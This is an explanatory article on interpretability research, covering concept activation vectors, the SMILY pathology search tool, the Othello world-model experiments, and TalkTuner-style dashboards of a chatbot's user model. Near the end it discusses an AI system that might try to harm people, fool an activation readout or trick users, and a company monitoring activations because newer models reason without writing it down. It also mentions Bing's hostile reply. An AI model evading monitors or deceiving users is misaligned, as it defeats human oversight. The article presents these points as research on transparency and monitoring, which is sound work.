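Been Kim, Wattenberg, Viégas and four colleagues at Google developed a method to test whether a trained network relies on a concept that people understand, such as stripes. The usual tool at the time was the saliency map, which marks the pixels that most affect a network's output for one picture. Big Picture had released SmoothGrad, a technique for improving such maps. But the maps don't directly measure how much ears matter to a network that recognizes cats, and a user who wants to know this has to look through them one by one. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) also cited evidence that networks with random settings produce maps similar to those of trained networks.

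Their method, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), lets the user define a concept with examples. To test whether stripes matter when a network recognizes zebras, the user gathers photos of striped things and random photos. About thirty images from a search engine can be enough. The network processes all the photos, and the software records the activations in one layer.

Suppose the layer has only two activations, so that each photo is a point on graph paper. The striped photos cluster around (5, 4) and the random ones around (1, 1). A linear classifier, which separates groups with a straight boundary, draws a line between the clusters. The concept activation vector is the direction at right angles to that line, pointing toward the striped photos. If both clusters are round and equally spread out, the vector runs from the center of the random cluster to the center of the striped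 one, 4 units across and 3 up. Scaled to a length of 1, it is (0.8, 0.6).

The next step is to find out whether moving in this direction makes the network more confident that it sees a zebra. For a given zebra photo, the software calculates how fast the network's zebra score $h$ rises or falls as each activation increases slightly. These rates form the gradient, $\nabla h$. Multiplying each rate by the matching part of the stripe direction $v$ and adding the results gives the photo's sensitivity to stripes:

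$$S = \nabla h \cdot v$$

Four zebra photos might give these results:

| Photo | Rate for first activation | Rate for second activation | Sensitivity to stripes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −1 | 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0 |
| B | 0.5 | −1 | 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 |
| D | 3 | 0 | 2.4 + 0 = 2.4 |

The TCAV score is the share of zebra photos with a positive sensitivity, here three out of four, or 0.75. It describes the whole class with one number, and the user doesn't have to retrain or change the network.

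Even a random set of photos produces a direction, so a single score may mean nothing. Kim and colleagues repeated the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random photos for comparison. They accepted a concept only if its scores differed from 0.5 by more than chance would explain.

The researchers applied the method to two widely used image networks. Many results matched common sense: red mattered for fire engines, stripes for zebras and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. These results suggest that the method works but reveal little new about the networks. For a stronger check, the researchers used a data set for which they knew roughly how much each concept should matter. The TCAV scores closely matched the expected values, while saliency maps did not convey those values to human viewers. The researchers also tested a network that diagnoses diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, and found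 the scores useful where the network diverged from a medical expert's knowledge.

The method tests only concepts that the user thinks of, and it assumes that the network represents each concept as a direction. The direction also captures whatever the example photos have in common, which may not be what the user had in mind. When Kim and colleagues built a direction from photos of CEOs and used it to sort pictures of stripes, the top three were pinstripes. When they sorted pictures of neckties using a direction for "model women", the top three all showed women. The researchers saw this as a way to uncover biases in the examples, but it also means that a high score for "CEO" could reflect the network's response to suits.

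The score also does not reflect the size of each effect. Photo D counts no more than photo A, and would count the same if its sensitivity were 0.01. Later researchers also averaged the sensitivities, which would give 1.15 for the four photos. Because the calculation is based on only a very small change in the activations, it does not show what would happen if someone removed all of a zebra's stripes.

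By 2021 TCAV was popular and researchers had applied it in a range of fields, according to *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021). The paper also showed that an attacker can manipulate the results of concept-based tools. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) presented TCAV as a way to go beyond pixels to ideas that people understand. Wattenberg and Viégas later trained classifiers on a chatbot's activations for the dashboards they built at Harvard.

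### Image search for pathologists

One early use of concept vectors was in a tool for pathologists, who often compare tissue they are examining for cancer with images from earlier patients. In prostate cancer, for example, a pathologist assigns a Gleason grade, which indicates the cancer's probable severity and helps determine the treatment. Tissue of different grades can look alike, so a pathologist who suspects grade 3 also wants to see similar-looking cases of grade 4. One pathologist described wanting "what else could this look like?" as a safety net.

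Cai, Reif and colleagues built a prototype search engine for this purpose, SMILY (Similar Medical Images Like Yours), and described it in *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (2019). Wattenberg and Viégas were among the paper's 11 authors, who worked at Google Brain and Google Health. A neural network trained on general rather than medical images turns each image into an embedding of 128 numbers. These serve as coordinates, so that similar images lie close together. When a doctor submits an image, SMILY shows about 15 of its nearest neighbors per page, with their diagnoses.

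The researchers designed the tool with three pathologists over several months, in hour-long sessions about every other week. They began with paper cutouts of search results. The pathologists' main complaint was that an image could be similar in the wrong way. A doctor might care about inflammation at one moment and want to ignore it the next, and no fixed measure of similarity can allow for that. The researchers left the network as it was and gave doctors three ways to steer the search:

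- **Region:** The doctor crops the image to one feature, such as a single gland, and the software searches for crops of similar size. If the crop is too long and thin for the network, a red outline shows which part the network will actually use.
- **Example:** Some features, such as a texture that pathologists called "silky", spread across the whole image. The doctor picks search results that show the feature well, and the software averages their embeddings to make a new query.
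- **Concept:** The doctor moves a slider for a medical concept such as "fused glands". Each slider uses a concept activation vector, which the software learns from images that users have marked.

The concept slider moves the query in the direction that represents a concept. Suppose each image had two coordinates instead of 128, the doctor's image was at (3, 2), and the direction for fused glands was (0.8, 0.6). Pushing the slider by 5 units would move the query to (7, 5), and the software would show the images nearest to that point, which are more likely to contain fused glands.

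Cai and colleagues evaluated SMILY in two studies with pathologists. The steering tools helped the pathologists find images that were more useful for diagnosis and increased their trust in the algorithm. The pathologists preferred SMILY to a traditional interface and thought they would be more likely to use it in practice, and their diagnoses were no less accurate with it.

The doctors also used the tools for more than narrowing a search. Some changed the query to learn what the algorithm responded to or to test how likely a diagnosis was. Others used the tools to work out whether a puzzling result was the algorithm's mistake or their own. This may be the most interesting finding, because it suggests that people can learn about a system they can't see into by adjusting it and watching how the results change.

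The evidence that SMILY would help patients is weaker. Accuracy stayed the same, and greater trust is a benefit only where the algorithm is reliable.

Other researchers soon worked on the same problem of fitting fallible AI into a pathologist's routine. Gu, Huang and colleagues built Impetus, a tool that helps doctors find tumors on slides, and studied how eight pathologists used it (*Lessons Learned from Designing an AI-Enabled Diagnosis Tool for Pathologists*, 2020). Impetus can take varying degrees of initiative, while SMILY relies on a doctor to submit an image and adjust the search.

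## Harvard and the effort to show users what AI systems represent, 2021–2026

Harvard announced in November 2020 that Wattenberg and Viégas would join its engineering school as Gordon McKay Professors of Computer Science. He started in fall 2021, and she was due to follow in spring 2022. They lead the Insight + Interaction Lab there. According to his Harvard faculty page, Wattenberg is also a Chandra Fellow at Harvard Business School and a faculty associate of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society. In February 2026 his Berkman Klein Center profile still listed him as a part-time member of PAIR, by then part of Google DeepMind.

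Around the time of the appointments, Wattenberg told Harvard SEAS that technology "should be a humanist endeavor". He also had a more scientific motive, since he was drawn to the puzzle of new deep learning systems that may work well though nobody quite knows how. At Harvard he has studied what neural networks represent internally and how to show this to users.

### A network that tracks an Othello board

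By 2022, language models, which are neural networks that predict the next word of a text, could solve logic puzzles and write basic code, but researchers disagreed about how they did it. Some thought the models had memorized a long list of statistical patterns, while others suspected the models had formed internal representations of some part of what the data describe, called world models.

Wattenberg, Viégas and four colleagues looked for an answer in the board game Othello, a setting simple enough to check. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same color, and the trapped discs then change color. A disc can change color many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show the current board.

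In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small version of the language model GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as A4 or H6. The network was not given the rules or a board, and nothing in its input showed that B4 is next to C4. After training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. To check for memorization, the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without the games that began with it. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02 percent.

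They then trained probes, small models that predict a property from a network's activations, to tell whether each square was empty, black or white. A linear probe, which only multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, was wrong at least 20 percent of the time. A probe with one extra layer was wrong as little as 1.7 percent of the time. The same kind of probe got about a quarter of the squares wrong on an untrained network, so its accuracy depended on what the trained network had learned.

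An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but the network might not use it. The researchers tested whether it did by editing the activations. Suppose a row contains a black disc, a white disc and an empty square, in that order. Black can play on the empty square because this traps the white disc. If the researchers change the activations until the probe classifies the white disc as black, the move no longer traps anything in that row. A network that relies on its internal board should then stop predicting the move, unless it is legal for some other reason.

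The predictions usually changed as expected. Across 1,000 edits, they differed from the legal moves on the edited board by an average of 0.12 moves, compared with 2.68 when the researchers didn't edit the activations. The method worked just as well, with an average of 0.06, on 1,000 boards that could never arise in a real game, so the network can't have memorized their legal moves.

Li and colleagues also used the edits to make a picture, coloring each square by how much changing it affected a prediction. They presented this idea as a generalization of Google's concept activation vectors. In the network trained on random games, the important squares were almost always the ones that made the move legal. In a second network, trained on games by championship players, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if it had learned some strategy.

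The original paper concluded that the network's representation of the board was essentially nonlinear. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the representation is linear when each disc is described as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than as black or white.

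This explains why the first linear probes did badly. Suppose one activation is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". A black disc gives +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is, and a white disc gives the opposite. A linear probe that used this number to tell black discs from white ones would do no better than chance. It could still identify empty squares, about 53 percent of the total, and guessing the color of the rest would bring its accuracy to about 76 percent. The linear probes in the two papers reached between 75 and 80 percent. When Nanda and colleagues used a linear probe to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead, it was right up to 99.6 percent of the time. They could also flip a disc in the model's representation of the board by adding a single direction to the activations, which worked as well as the more laborious editing in the first study.

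The internal board does not explain everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, the network often computed the legal moves before the layer where the probes could read the whole board. At that stage of the game, fewer squares are empty and more of them are legal moves, so a shortcut may be enough to find them.

Researchers outside Harvard have since repeated the basic result. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models of different designs on Othello and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board. The original finding is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one small network. The replication is weaker evidence about models trained on ordinary text, where nobody can write down the true state of the world for a probe to predict.

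### What counts as a world model

Wattenberg and his colleagues had seen heated arguments about world models in which it wasn't clear what people were disagreeing about. They proposed a definition in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025). In the case of Othello, let $\alpha$ be the step that turns a game into a list of moves, $f_1$ the network's early layers, which turn the list into activations, and $g$ a probe that reads a board from the activations. Let $\varphi_1$ be the ordinary way of finding the board, by following the game. The network contains a world model if both routes lead to the same board:

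$$\varphi_1 = g \circ f_1 \circ \alpha$$

Both $\varphi_1$ and $g$ must be simple. Otherwise, a complex enough probe could compute the board from anything that preserved the list of moves, and the result would reveal nothing about the network.

Even a simple probe can succeed for uninteresting reasons, so the three researchers added further conditions. Under one of them, a world model counts as "learned" only if an equally simple function can't extract it directly from the input. One of their examples comes from dynamical systems, the subject of Wattenberg's doctorate. According to a theorem by the mathematician Floris Takens, a long enough series of measurements of a single quantity usually contains a distorted copy of the whole system that produced it. Finding such a copy inside a network would not by itself show that the network had learned it, because the copy was already in the data.

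A world model is "emergent" if it can't be read just as easily from the network's output. A network whose task is to rate the sentiment of reviews will obviously represent sentiment, so that representation isn't emergent. A world model is "causal" if changing it predictably changes some aspect of the output, as the Othello edits did. A "local" world model works only for some inputs, and the researchers speculated that this is the most anyone can hope to find in a general-purpose system.

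Their definition concerns what happens inside a network, not how well it performs. A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe by looking up move sequences in a table, but it would be unhelpful to say that it had a model of the game. The definition is deliberately weak, so a network can satisfy it without being able to simulate an action's consequences. Real networks meet it only approximately. The researchers noted that the Othello network uses brittle rules of thumb alongside its internal representation of the board, so a probe can read a world model correctly and still account for only part of the network's behavior.

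### The argument for dashboards

In 2023 Viégas asked ChatGPT in her native Portuguese what to wear to a formal work event. It recommended a suit and addressed her as a man. When she suggested a dress, it agreed and began to address her as a woman. Weaver (2025) recounts the exchange in *Inside the Black Box*, an article for the Berkman Klein Center. Portuguese grammar often forces a speaker to choose a gender for the listener. Viégas and Wattenberg suspected that ChatGPT had an internal model of the user's gender in every language, and that Portuguese made it visible.

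Viégas and Wattenberg developed the idea in a speculative essay, *The System Model and the User Model* (2023), and in a later article for The Bridge, the magazine of the National Academy of Engineering. In *Dashboards for AI* (2025), they argue that a chatbot should have instruments as well as a text box. They reason that since cars have gas gauges and ovens have thermometers, a neural network with 100 billion parameters should have something similar.

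Their argument starts from the premise that neural networks contain interpretable models of the world, even where no engineer designed one. Their main reason is that people who look for such representations often find them. They concede that this is controversial, and they call the opposite view, that a language model is only a haphazard collection of statistics, "certainly plausible". But their argument doesn't depend on the strongest form of the premise, because displaying a few interpretable models could still be useful even if the rest of the network were a mass of inscrutable memorized patterns.

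The argument also requires that someone can read the models while the system is running. For this, the pair cite probes, concept activation vectors and sparse autoencoders, a technique for finding many interpretable features automatically. They point out that researchers have often controlled a network's output by changing what these methods found, which suggests that the readings are more than coincidence.

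The last premise is that users would benefit from seeing the readings. Viégas and Wattenberg think two models will matter in almost any application. The User Model is the system's internal representation of the person using it, and the System Model is its representation of itself. Their example is a widely reported conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot told someone, "You have not been a good user," and called itself a good chatbot. A display might have warned the user that the system's representation of them had become negative, much as a light on a car's dashboard warns of low fuel. It might also show whether the system is producing fiction or nonfiction, if the system has an internal feature that tracks the difference.

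This premise has the least evidence behind it, and the two authors say that only extensive experiments can show which features are useful. Some accurate information may do harm. For example, a programming assistant might correctly estimate that a programmer is unskilled, but some people would find it insulting to see that estimate displayed. They suggest applying an old rule for speech to each feature of a User Model by asking whether it is true, necessary and kind.

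They also consider two ways dashboards could backfire. One is that a malicious user might watch the readings to learn how to push a chatbot into harmful behavior. They accept that this may be true but compare the dashboard to a speedometer, which tempts some drivers to see how fast the car can go and still makes driving safer overall. The comparison is a little generous, because an attacker who finds a prompt that works can share it with thousands of people.

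The other danger comes from the system itself. If an AI system tried to harm people, a readout would give them information the system might not have, but the system might learn to fool the readout or trick users into telling it what they see. Viégas and Wattenberg want more research on this and suggest a social norm against telling a robot its own emotions. That norm could help keep users from revealing the readout, but it wouldn't help if training had changed the system's activations so that the probe no longer detected the harmful behavior.

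They hope dashboards will eventually support regulation too. Speed limits work because every car has a speedometer, and people can't agree on limits for AI systems while they can't see the relevant quantities.

### TalkTuner

The lab had already built a dashboard of this kind to see how people would react. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, describe the prototype, TalkTuner, which displays part of a chatbot's User Model beside the conversation. They used LLaMa2Chat-13B, a chatbot from Meta whose activations anyone can inspect, and chose four attributes: age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. (Weaver's article adds race, which is not in the paper.)

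To train the probes, the researchers needed conversations with users whose attributes they knew. No suitable collection existed, so they used GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat itself to generate 13,900 conversations. They might, for example, instruct a model to write a chat in which the user is male and the conversation reflects it. They then used GPT-4 to classify the imaginary users' attributes from the text. Its classifications matched the intended labels in 88 percent of conversations for age, 93 percent for gender and 95 percent for socioeconomic status, but were unreliable for education. The researchers dropped a non-binary category because the generated conversations had problems such as confusing gender identity with sexual orientation.

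To get a reading, the software adds an unfinished sentence after the user's last message, such as "I think the age of this user is", and records the activations at its end. Each category has its own linear probe, which multiplies the activations $x$ by weights $\theta$, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x\cdot\theta}}$$

With only two activations, 3 and 2, and weights of 1 and −0.5, the total would be 2 and the probability 0.88. The real probes use 5,120 activations.

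Changing the User Model requires adding a direction to the activations, as in the Othello experiments. The reading probe supplies one, but Chen and colleagues got better results from separate control probes trained on the activations at the end of the user's last message. They suggested that these activations reflect the many tasks users ask for, not just the artificial task of naming an attribute.

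They tested the control probes with 30 questions per attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They had the chatbot answer each question twice, for example with the user set to male and then to female, and asked GPT-4 to match each answer to its setting.

| Attribute | Categories | Accuracy of reading probes | Success of control probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Child, adolescent, adult, older adult | 98% | 100% |
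| Gender | Male, female | 94% | 93% |
| Education | Some schooling, high school, college and beyond | 96% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | Lower, middle, upper | 97% | 97% |

Some of the changes affected the information the chatbot gave as well as its tone. When asked about travel to Hawaii, it first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it said there were no direct flights.

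The dashboard shows the most likely category for each attribute and the system's confidence as a percentage. All four attributes begin as "unknown" and change as the conversation goes on. A user who disagrees can click an arrow to pin a category at 100 percent or zero, and the chatbot then answers again.

Nineteen people tried the system. They asked for advice on an outfit for a friend's birthday party, a travel itinerary and an exercise plan. They used an ordinary chatbot for one task, a chatbot with the dashboard for another, and one with the dashboard and its controls for the third. After six turns of conversation, the dashboard showed their age, gender and education correctly 78 percent of the time on average. Averaged over all turns, it was correct more often for men (70.4 percent) than for women (58.6 percent).

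The 78 percent figure may overstate the dashboard's accuracy. All 19 participants had at least a college degree, and 17 were between 18 and 34, so the study tested the dashboard on only one education category and almost entirely on one age category. It couldn't show how often the system would mistake a retired person for a student, or underestimate someone who had left school early.

The participants' discoveries are more persuasive than the accuracy figures. Nearly half found biased responses. When one man who had asked for a 10-day trip to the Maldives set his status to low, the chatbot shortened the trip to eight days, a kind of bias the researchers hadn't expected. Three participants got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. Another participant, a woman, also got better answers that way and said it made her sad that the settings that produced them didn't match her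 own profile.

Participants rated their wish to see the dashboard's User Model at 6.1 out of 7 and their wish to use its controls at 6.0, but five described the chatbot's inferences about them as uncomfortable, and seven worried about privacy. People trusted the chatbot more when it was right about them and less when they caught it stereotyping. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that the group was small and highly educated, and that they had studied only one chatbot, with probes trained on invented conversations.

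### Whose stereotypes?

Viégas and Wattenberg took TalkTuner to a workshop on interpretability at the Berkman Klein Center in 2025. Weaver reported that some participants worried that probes can reflect stereotypes more than insight. The concern is reasonable, because TalkTuner's probes learned from text that a language model wrote to imitate people such as an older woman or a poor man, and they may have learned to recognize a caricature. The test of the control probes doesn't rule this out, because GPT-4 counted a change as successful if it could match the answer to the attribute, and a stereotyped answer is easy to match.

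But a stereotype on the display may also accurately reflect a stereotype in the chatbot. The dashboard classified one man in the study as female while the chatbot kept suggesting dresses. Although the dashboard had his gender wrong, it correctly showed how the chatbot was treating him, which is its purpose. The researchers saw this several times. Using real conversations instead of only synthetic ones, as the workshop proposed, would help distinguish the two explanations.

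Wattenberg doesn't seem to expect chatbots to be free of assumptions. He told Weaver that people don't expect another person to be a blank slate and should treat AI the same way, as "something that has a point of view". He thinks a system that gives opposite answers to different users could be tailoring its answers usefully or doing something problematic. A user who sees only one answer can't tell which is happening.

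### Other readouts, for users and for developers

Dashboards for ordinary users are still rare. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) classifies tools that let people inspect or change a network's internal representations. It lists only three for lay users: TalkTuner and two versions of an interface called neural transparency.

Pat Pataranutaporn, Anthony Baez and Sheer Karny of the MIT Media Lab introduced that interface in *Neural Transparency* (2025) for people who create their own chatbots by writing instructions. For each trait, such as empathy or flattery, the researchers get a direction from the difference between a model's activations when a prompt calls for the trait and when a prompt calls for its opposite. When someone writes instructions for a new chatbot, the software measures the resulting activations along each direction and shows the chatbot's likely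 personality as a ring-shaped chart before the conversation starts. In Viégas and Wattenberg's terms, the interface displays a System Model, whereas TalkTuner displays a User Model.

The MIT study also tested whether a display changes what people do. Participants misjudged their chatbots on 11 of 15 traits. The chart increased their trust but didn't change how they designed the chatbots, Pataranutaporn said in MIT's *3 Questions* (2026). This complicates the dashboard argument, because a display that raises trust without changing behavior may only reassure people. A follow-up, *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026), had more encouraging results with a display that, like TalkTuner's, updates during the conversation. Pataranutaporn said people became significantly better at anticipating changes in the chatbot's behavior and were less likely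 to be overconfident about it.

AI companies also read activations, but for their own staff to use. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote that his team had shifted from its long-term aim of fully understanding neural networks to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. This work includes monitoring activations to catch misbehavior during training and after release. Developers have mostly relied on reading what a model writes, including its written reasoning, but newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models.

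Viégas and Wattenberg had likewise warned that a system may have information about its internal processes that it "cannot or will not express". Their remedy differs in that users would see the readings. Anthropic can inspect the activations of its own models, but an outside lab can build a tool like TalkTuner only for a model whose developer has released it. Participants at the Berkman Klein workshop therefore proposed giving companies policy incentives to open their models and letting users see the traits that a chatbot infers about them.
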